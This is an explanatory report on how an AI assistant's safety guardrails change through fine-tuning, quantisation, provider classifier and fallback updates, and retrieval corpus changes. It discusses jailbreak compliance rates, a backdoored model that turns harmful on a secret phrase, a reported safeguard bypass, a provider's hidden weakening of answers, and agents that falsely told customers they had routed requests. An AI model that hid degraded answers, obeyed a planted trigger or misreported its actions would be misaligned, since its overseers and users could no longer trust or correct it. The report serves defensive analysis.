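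The customer may not be able to keep the fine-tuned model either. Microsoft does not let customers download models they fine-tune for its serverless service, so they cannot hash or store the weights. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, which for GPT-4.1 means 14 January 2027. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January. A hospital that uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will have to rely on prompts alone or fine-tune elsewhere, perhaps with an open-weight model.

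Anyone can fine-tune a downloadable model and publish the result. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This is good evidence that many developers build on open weights, though it doesn't show how many hospitals or banks use the derivatives.

Han and Takahashi compared eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's instruction-tuned version. The eight models' safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, but ranged from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The lowest score belonged to Meta's base model, which had no instruction tuning. Excluding that model, the average drop was about 3 points. A version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower than Meta's instruction-tuned version, which suggests that the combined score is not very sensitive.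 In a second family, based on Qwen3 1.7B, safety did not fall on average.

### Merging and distillation

Developers can also make a new model by merging existing ones, without further training. If two models share the original weights W and fine-tuning changed those weights by A in one model and B in the other, a simple merge is

W + A + λB,

where λ sets how strongly the second change counts. B can come from safety training, so a merge can repair refusals as well as damage them. Seth and colleagues used a related method to raise the refusal rate of their legal model from 51.9% to 72.8%. Paramkusham got no such benefit from merging, and harmful answers rose by 1.3 points on average. An earlier version of Paramkusham's software had also combined the changes incorrectly, giving the safety change less weight than intended and leaving part of it out. Two developers could therefore describe the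 same merge in the same words and publish different weights.

Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, is a small Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. It contains none of R1's weights, so R1's safety results don't apply to it. A distilled model can refuse requests only if the training answers included refusals or the small model already refused before distillation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues showing that distillation can also spread misalignment.

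### Quantisation

4-bit quantisation restricts every weight in a small group to one of 16 values, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its usual size. The compressed model is often nearly as capable as the original, but many developers check only its capability.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether text quality is a reliable sign of safety after compression, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Of 11 versions compressed with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, seven had refusal rates that fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B. Milder compression, at roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points.

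Kaya found smaller changes, in both directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round refusals. Its 4-bit version complied with 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so this was not a clear improvement. Qwen2.5 3B became more harmful only when Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply. In that test, its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model showed no significant change.

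The two researchers got different results even for the same model. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by more than 20 points with both 4-bit methods. They used different requests and different compressed files, so both could be right. In Kaya's further experiments, random errors as large as the real rounding errors had almost no effect on average, but scaling the real errors up or down changed the model's behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which a label such as "4-bit" doesn't identify, so someone has to compare each compressed file with its original.

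For that comparison, the hospital would need rates over many questions rather than a single changed answer. Even 8-bit versions, whose overall rates barely changed, got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of Kaya's prompts.

A host can also compress the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while writing an answer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates for 320 harmful requests. At 8 bits, the rates hardly changed, but at 2 bits the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.3% to 34.7%. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's rate fell by only about 2 points, yet the model answered a fifth of the requests it had previously refused and refused others it had previously answered. Compressing the cache doesn't alter the weight files, so their hash stays the same. Most hosts don't even disclose the precision of the weights, and a customer would have little chance of noticing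 a change to the cache.

### What a derivative inherits

A vendor might fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on medical conversations, compress it to 4 bits and tell a hospital that the assistant is "built on Llama 3.1". That description is true, but Meta's safety report for Llama 3.1, even if accurate, covers different weights. In Seth and colleagues' experiment, medical fine-tuning alone reduced the model's refusal rate from 80.3% to 56.5%. Whether the vendor takes on a provider's duties under EU law depends on how much it changed the model, but a change too small to trigger those duties could still weaken a guardrail.

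A model card, the description a publisher posts with a model, can help by naming the original model, the training data and the tests. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models for their study, but even some of those had cards with no note on safety. A card is also only the publisher's account, and it may describe an earlier version of the files.

A digital signature gives firmer evidence about the files. The publisher hashes them and signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed those exact files. Meta's signature on the original files would not match the vendor's compressed version. The vendor could sign the new files, which would show that they came from the vendor, but not that they were derived from Llama 3.1 or that the compressed model still refuses any requests.

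The vendor could record the steps in between in a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into the product. For a model, it would give the hash of the original weights, the training data, any merged models, and the compression software with its version and settings. If researchers later found a fault in the original model, the hospital could quickly see that its assistant might share it. The hospital would still be relying on the vendor's word, and an omission would be hard to spot, but it could check parts of the list. With the uncompressed files and the exact software and settings, it could repeat a simple compression and see whether the hashes match. Repeating the fine-tuning would be much harder, because the vendor may be unable to share patients' conversations and because training on different hardware can give slightly different weights.

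Testing cannot fill every gap in this history. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of their ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase. A hospital that downloaded and tested such a model from an unknown publisher would probably approve it.

### Holding the weights

The hospital could avoid many of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It would download the files, hash them, test them and keep a copy. Nobody outside could then update or retire the model, or redirect requests to another one. The weights would move from H(t), the part of the configuration the hospital cannot inspect, to V(t), the part it can. Because the hospital would control the machine, it could check the hash each time the software loaded the model. A regulator would still have to trust the hospital's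 account of that check.

The hospital would lose the provider's filters and patches, and it might start with a weaker model. In Nakao and Takemoto's robot tests, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the proprietary models ran on the providers' own services, where filters may have helped, and many of the open models were small or old. Larger and newer open models did better, but a hospital with modest hardware would probably be choosing among the smaller ones.

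Written instructions are a poor substitute for lost safeguards. Nakao and Takemoto gave the 17 models with the highest violation rates reminders to behave responsibly, but the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One of these models, a small medical model from Google, began to refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

A hospital that freezes a model's weights also keeps the model's faults. If the developer fixes a weakness in a later version, someone at the hospital has to notice, download the new files, repeat any fine-tuning and compression, and have the pharmacists read another 500 test answers. A hospital without staff for this work could keep running a model with a known weakness for years.

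## Safety filters and routing that the provider can change

A hospital that rents its model from a provider has to accept any changes the provider makes to the safety filters. Pinning a snapshot doesn't prevent these changes, because Anthropic's promise about fixed model names excludes safety classifiers and routing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By the end of August, it had replaced one of the model's safeguards, trained new versions of two classifiers and changed the model that answered blocked biology questions, while customers continued to request the model as claude-fable-5.

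### How a classifier blocks a request

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, describes the cybersecurity check. As the model processes each conversation, a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of a prohibited subject. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

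In simplified form, the classifier gives a conversation x a score s(x), and the system blocks it if

s(x) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Anthropic can change what gets blocked by retraining the classifier, which alters s, or by moving τ. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

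Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results. Toxicology is one of the subjects Anthropic restricts, so a page about overdoses retrieved by the hospital's assistant could trigger a block even if the patient had asked only when to take a tablet.

### Refusal and fallback

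Anthropic's own apps fall back to a less capable model from the company's Opus line when a request is blocked, and they show the user a notice naming the model that answered. Customers who use the API, the interface for software, get a refusal by default, but they can write their own retry or, on some services, ask Anthropic's servers to do it. A pharmacist who tries a question in the Claude app might therefore get an answer from Opus, while a patient who asks the hospital's assistant the same question gets a refusal.

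The refusal arrives with the same success code as an ordinary answer, so Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will miss it. If the classifier fired before the model wrote anything, the response contains no text, only a code that gives refusal as the reason for stopping. Software that doesn't check for that code might send the patient an empty message.

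Some safeguards exist only in the app. Anthropic found in tests that the new model was worse than the previous one in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the app's system prompt. A hospital that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it would have to add a similar fix.

### The launch and the hidden limit

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that Opus 4.8 would answer requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation attempts. It reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

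The rate was much higher in some subjects. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from an optional setting in the customer's request.

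Anthropic also placed a limit on requests for help with developing frontier AI models, which it described only in the 319-page system card and not in the launch announcement. Press accounts disagree about what this limit did. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the system switched to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a similar account. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

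The system card supports Goldman. The software developer Willison (2026) copied its original wording the day after the launch: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead make the model less effective by altering the prompt, using steering vectors to shift the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also reproduces the passage.

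Anthropic rewrote that part of the card on 11 June, but another part still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", since replaced by forwarding requests to a weaker model. The accounts of a hidden swap probably come from confusing the original limit with its replacement. A hospital that had saved only a link to the card could no longer read the original description.

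Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so few hospitals would have encountered it. The method still matters to every customer, because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers and a log of model names would not have revealed the limit.

AI researchers objected immediately, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It told developers that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, starting that week, and that API refusals would include a reason (message reproduced in Willison, 2026).

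Smaller changes may have come without any announcement. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on 10 June, and that the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. One question is thin evidence, but Anthropic had said that it would keep refining the classifiers after launch, which could explain the difference.

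### Suspension, return and later changes

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have needed an already tested replacement for almost three weeks.

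Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and warned that it would also stop harmless requests more often during routine coding. Many users still concluded that the model had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside testing company showed within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Logs can show which model answered, but outsiders can't inspect the weights, so the claim that they were unchanged presumably rests on Anthropic's word.

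On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, but Opus 5 now answers those requests instead of Opus 4.8.

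Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September under a new name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release again describes one model in two configurations. According to paddo, cybersecurity safeguards caused Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. In June, Fable 5 had scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, and 20.9% of its attempts had switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The same source also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, a fallback can protect against misuse of the stronger model's knowledge while giving the customer a model that is easier to manipulate.

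Anthropic changed the rules for older models even when it gave new models their own names. In October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that could fall back to Opus. By December, the page also covered Fable 5.2, and Anthropic blocked such attempts on all three Fable models without a fallback. Requests about frontier AI development now fell back to Opus 5.

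### What the API response records

An API customer can find out a good deal about a refusal or fallback from the response itself.

| Part of the response | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model | The model that produced the returned answer |
| Stop reason | Whether the request ended in a refusal |
| Refusal category | The policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. It can be empty |
| Fallback block | The point where another model took over, the names of both models and the refusal category |
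| List of attempts | Each model that ran, with the amount of text it processed |

This is more information about routing than Abraham and Bucknall found in any provider's responses. But the hospital's software has to read several of these fields together to get the right answer.

After a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered. If the customer has turned on server-side fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to that model. Those later responses contain no fallback block, because no model refused on that turn. For example, a patient's question about a virus might fall back to Opus. If the patient then asks whether to take the evening tablet, Opus may answer that as well, even though the tablet question would not have triggered the classifier by itself. Software that counts fallback blocks would miss this, but the model field and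 the list of attempts would show it. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort, so Fable 5 might answer the tablet question instead.

One reply can also contain text from two models. Many assistants stream an answer, displaying each part as the model writes it. If a classifier fires partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. The start of the response names Fable 5, so a program that logs only that name would attribute the whole reply to Fable 5, including the part the fallback model wrote.

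Customers who use server-side fallback can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three of their own. Anthropic's default depends on the requested model and the refusal category, and the company can change it. Anthropic does not publish the default routes for each model through its API, so the customer learns the route only when a request takes it. The hospital would do better to name a model that its pharmacists have tested. It would also have to check that model's capacity, because the customer gets the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

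When a classifier blocks a request, the response gives a category and a short explanation, but Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording is not stable. The response omits the classifier's score, the threshold and the passage that triggered the block, and Anthropic documents no field for the classifier's version. When a request goes through normally, no documented field shows that a classifier checked it. The hospital can therefore show that a classifier blocked a particular request, but not which version blocked it, or that any classifier checked the requests that got ordinary answers.

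### The same question in June and August

Suppose the hospital had built its assistant on claude-fable-5 with fallback turned on. A patient asks whether a slightly high potassium result matters, given the tablets they take for blood pressure. In early June, when Anthropic was blocking almost all biology questions, Opus 4.8 would probably have answered. Without fallback, the patient would have received no answer. In late August, Fable 5 itself would probably have answered, because Anthropic gives interpreting lab results as an example of what the new classifier allows.

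The August answer could well be better. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health tasks, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. But a more capable model might also give more specific advice, such as skipping tomorrow's tablet until a doctor has seen the result. The hospital's dosing check would have to recognise such advice in Fable 5's wording.

The hospital's earlier tests would give little evidence of how well the check did this. Suppose the biology classifier had caused 60 of the hospital's 500 test messages to fall back to Opus 4.8 in June. If the 85% reduction applied evenly, only 9 of them would fall back in late August, and Fable 5 would answer the other 51. The pharmacists would have seen only Opus 4.8's answers to those 51 messages. The real number could be higher or lower, since Anthropic measured the reduction across its own products, not on messages from patients.

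A hospital that uses Fable 5 through a cloud company might not know when the change took effect. Anthropic's help page dates the update to 6 August on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". The page still had this wording in December, so either the update had not reached those hosts after four months or nobody had corrected the page. Responses don't include the classifier version, so the hospital would have to send test questions to find out whether it had the update.

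### Safety routing at OpenAI

OpenAI has also used routing as a safeguard. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's aim was to give more careful answers, while Anthropic's fallback is meant to keep the strongest model's knowledge away from people who might misuse it.

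Both arrangements make the system harder to test because the content of a message can determine which model answers it. A tester who asks ten routine questions might learn nothing about the model that would answer a desperate patient. OpenAI's announcement concerned ChatGPT, however, and the same routing may not apply when a hospital requests a particular model through the API.

### Secrecy and notice

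Anthropic said it hid the limit on AI development because people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a refusal can try something else, so a visible safeguard has to withstand many attempts and takes time to build. Anthropic argued that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives. The launch figures are weak evidence for this. The hidden limit was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, while the visible safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions, but the safeguards covered different subjects and one session can contain many requests.

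Providers have a stronger argument for making some changes without advance notice. Anthropic trained its new cybersecurity classifier while Fable 5 was suspended. If the model had still been on sale, a contract requiring 30 days' notice of every change would have left a known bypass open for a month. Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

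But this is an argument for speed, and a provider can act quickly and still tell its customers. Hiding the effect on an individual answer is harder to defend. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Understanding AI, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". When the hospital's software detects a refusal, it can pass the question to a nurse, but it cannot detect a deliberately weakened answer, and the nurse might not notice either. Anthropic used the method only for AI development, but customers now know that a provider can weaken answers this way and that the API response would look normal.

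Providers can also make probing more expensive without hiding refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said in August that customers would not pay for requests refused before the model had written anything. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in biology and two other categories where it measured few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. Someone who makes thousands of attempts in these categories now has to pay for the refused ones, but honest customers can still see every refusal. The hospital would also pay for its false positives, but the charge would be small compared with the value of knowing about them.

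Disclosing the classifier's version would probably give attackers little help. The version could be an arbitrary string that changes whenever Anthropic alters the classifier's training or threshold. Attackers would learn that something had changed, but they can already find this out by resending a request that used to get through. The hospital can't detect changes as easily, because it doesn't know which of its patients' questions a change will affect. With the string in its logs, it would know when to repeat its tests and which answers came from before the change.

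Exact scores are more dangerous to disclose because an attacker could use them to see whether each attempt came closer to getting through. Thresholds, training examples and details of an unfixed bypass could also help attackers. The date, subject and general direction of a change reveal much less. Anthropic published all three for the August biology update, along with an estimate of the change's size.

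The amount of notice customers get could depend on the kind of change. When a provider urgently tightens a filter, it could change the version string at once and explain why after closing the bypass. The August update mostly allowed harmless questions through, and Anthropic had worked on it for several weeks. Two weeks' notice would have given attackers little they couldn't discover on the day, and the hospital's pharmacists could have prepared to test the new answers. Instead, the announcement came a day after the update date given on the help page.

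Independent testers could examine the details that providers can't safely publish. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with US government partners for testing, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new cybersecurity classifier. A tester with similar access could run a standard set of clinical questions against each version of a classifier and publish the share blocked. A hospital could then look up the version string in its log and see roughly how often the classifier blocks questions like those its patients ask, without learning the rules behind it.

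## Changes to the retrieval corpus

The hospital has only partial control over guardrails that depend on its retrieval corpus. Staff can edit much of the corpus, decide which leaflets and policies go in, and read every one, but search software picks the few passages the model receives for each question. Adding a leaflet can therefore change which older passages the model receives, even though every older document is still there.

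### How retrieval picks passages

Software first splits each document into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the software compares this with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity,

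s(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The software ranks the passages by this score and adds the top k to the prompt.

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* describes a typical clinical set-up. The researchers split three heart guidelines and a scientific statement into 500-character passages that overlapped by 100 characters, and retrieved five passages per search (k = 5). Each search therefore gave the model at most 2,500 characters, or about 400 words, from all four documents combined.

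Some systems match words as well as meanings. BM25, a keyword method, scores a passage higher if it shares words with the question, especially rare ones.

### Rules kept in documents

Many institutions have too many rules to fit in a system prompt, so they keep them in the corpus. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents on its products, procedures and internal rules. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the assistant to cancel it. An assistant that didn't find those rules would probably freeze the card.

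The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists a top score of 51.3%. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best score in March was still 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents each task required.

File permissions can also act as a guardrail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's files, shows employees only what they already have permission to see (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). If someone shared a confidential file too widely years ago, Copilot can now find it for anyone with access. Labelling the file "Highly Confidential" may not help, because there may be no rule that makes Copilot act on the label (Bertram, 2026, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*).

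Microsoft can also change what a label does. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that one label setting began to block more features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that the change applied automatically to existing labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep files classified as sensitive out of answers from the AI tool Cowork. Both changes protect confidential files, but if a hospital had classified its medicines policy as sensitive, a control like the second could hide the policy from the assistant along with the patient records.

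### How a rule drops out of the prompt

The hospital's system prompt instructs the model to mark an answer for review if it involves a dose. Suppose dosing advice is defined in the hospital's medicines policy, which is in the corpus. The definition includes telling a patient to skip a tablet, double it or carry on as usual. In May, the pharmacy adds two leaflets about blood thinners. The table shows invented search results for the patient who missed an evening tablet, with k = 5.

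| Passage | Similarity | Rank in March | Rank in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet: missed doses | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug reference: missed doses | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| New leaflet: taking tablets on time | 0.80 | Not yet added | 3 |
| Leaflet: signs of bleeding | 0.78 | 3 | 4 |
| New leaflet: travelling with blood thinners | 0.76 | Not yet added | 5 |
| **Medicines policy: what counts as dosing advice** | **0.74** | **4** | **6** |
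| Clinic telephone numbers | 0.71 | 5 | 7 |

In June the model doesn't receive the policy, although nobody has edited it and its score is the same as in March. The model still has the short instruction about doses, but without the policy it may not identify "carry on with your evening tablet as before" as dosing advice. Only the hospital's final check could then stop the answer from going out unreviewed.

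With this kind of search, a passage's rank depends only on how many passages score higher, so adding documents can lower a rule's rank but never raise it. Rules written for staff are probably most at risk, because a patient's question usually has more in common with a patient leaflet than with a policy about review. Each new leaflet is therefore likely to compete with the policy for a place in the search results.

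Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of displacement in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. They ran 100 searches on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and ran the searches again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results stayed in the top 50. With one type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the question. The results that stayed kept exactly the same order, as in the table above. The test doesn't show how often a passage would drop out of the top five.

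Many of a system's failures can occur because it did not retrieve the relevant rule. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), AI models built customer-support agents from more than 10,000 documents belonging to a simulated airline. Among agents that searched passages of the original documents, nearly half of the failed checks involved a rule that the search had not returned. Agents that could look through the same files with read-only commands almost never failed for this reason, but they made more mistakes in applying the rules they had.

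The hospital could avoid the problem in the table by moving the definition of dosing advice into the system prompt, where search results can't displace it. It could also have the orchestration layer add the policy to every question about medicines. Either would work for a few rules, but not for a bank's hundreds of documents.

### Other ways the passages can change

Deleting a rule can be worse than letting it rank lower, because the model may substitute something else. Devanathan and colleagues removed decisive clauses from two rules, and the agents' success rate fell by a median of 15 percentage points. One clause named the team responsible for a certain kind of request. Without it, an agent should have left the team blank or passed the request to a person. Six of the seven models built agents that failed all of these tickets. The agents sent the requests to a team named only in a retired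 note and told customers they had done so.

If a hospital keeps everything, the old versions also cause trouble. The airline's agents resolved about seven in ten tickets when they had all the rules they needed, but only about one in three when six or more outdated versions were also present.

The way software splits documents also affects the answers. A leaflet might tell patients to take a missed tablet as soon as they remember, then say in the next sentence that they shouldn't if the next dose is nearly due. If the split falls between the two sentences, the model may receive the advice without the exception. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of splitting the same reference text on care after nose surgery. Doctors judged 50% of the answers accurate when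 the software split the text mainly by length, and 87% when it followed changes of topic and gave each passage a short heading. The search found 40% of the relevant material with the first method and 88% with the second. The study used only 30 questions and an old model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, but a difference this large suggests that a vendor could noticeably change an assistant's answers by splitting the same documents differently.

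A new embedding model can change the results for every question. Wang, Tallent and colleagues compared three models on the same 5,000 documents and found that any two shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. Vectors from one model are also of little use with another. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a modern model searched an index built with a much simpler one. Recall, the share of correct results found, was only about 21% of its level after a full rebuild.

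The usual upgrade is therefore to embed every document again, build a second index, switch to it and retire the old one. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested a gradual method, in which the old index supplies candidates and the new model embeds and re-ranks them as questions arrive. This gives users better results sooner. But each question can change the index a little, so a hospital could not name a single date on which its search changed.

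Rebuilding an index can change a ranking even when the documents and settings stay the same. *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (Lin and Yang, 2018) found that Lucene, a widely used search library, broke ties in score by the order in which it had added the documents, which could differ between builds. If the fifth and sixth passages tie, a rebuild could swap them. Software can avoid this by breaking ties with a fixed document identifier.

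Changes to permissions can remove passages from search results without deleting the documents. If someone moves the medicines policy to a restricted folder, the assistant's account may lose access to it, and the search may return the next-best passages without an error.

Live web search is the hardest case to control. Publishers edit their pages and search engines change their rankings, and neither has to tell the hospital. The hospital can save the pages its assistant received, but it can't copy the whole web or a search engine's index. For their web retrieval study, *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) chose the pages in advance and saved copies so that such changes would not affect their results.

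### How retrieved text affects refusals

Passages that contain no rules can still change how a model treats a request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For each question, the search returned the top five paragraphs from about 20.5 million in Wikipedia. An automated judge classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and the table shows the share judged unsafe.

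| Model | No retrieval | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
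| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Unsafe passages made unsafe answers much more likely, but they appeared for only 5.3% of the questions, so most unsafe answers followed searches that returned only safe passages. Llama 3 8B's overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and 81.8% of its unsafe answers followed such searches.

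An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. In some, the model had put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking devices into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, it had added harmful details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, but they didn't test this.

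A single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make the model less safe. The hospital could address its ranking problem by raising k from 5 to 10, which would bring the medicines policy back into the prompt, but the extra passages might also weaken the model's refusals.

Gemma's low rate is misleading. It was poor at using documents, and refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test.

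Newer work supports only part of these findings. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models and chose the documents themselves, so search quality could not affect the results. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when one of the documents contained the harmful information. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3% with them. When the documents covered the same topic but did not contain the answer, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly less safe. Random documents made every model safer, so prompt length alone does not explain the unsafe answers.

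Nawal and colleagues found that even pages warning against a harmful act could make models more likely to help with it. They scored answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open-weight models, the average rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with a warning page. Pages on unrelated subjects did not have this effect. The increase was much smaller for most closed models (0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model), but it was 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

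A hospital's corpus contains many warnings about overdoses and dangerous combinations of medicines. These experiments don't show how such warnings affect answers to ordinary dosing questions, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left medical advice out of their test. But the experiments do show that a model's safety score without documents is a poor guide to its safety with them. The hospital should therefore test its dosing rule with retrieval switched on, using the corpus that patients' questions will search.

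Retrieved text can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved passages led models to refuse harmless questions in medicine, chemistry and general subjects.

Retrieved documents can also trigger the provider's filters, because Anthropic's classifiers check them as well as the patient's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* shows that this applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as well as the Fable models. Adding a document to the corpus could therefore cause new refusals or, if the hospital had turned on fallback, change which model answers.

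### Planted documents

Some corpora contain text from sources the institution has no reason to trust, such as web pages, customers' uploads or a shared folder that many staff can edit. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how a few hostile documents could affect search results. They used two scientific collections, of 5,183 and 3,633 documents, and planted five documents aimed at each test question. The planted documents made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection at a time.

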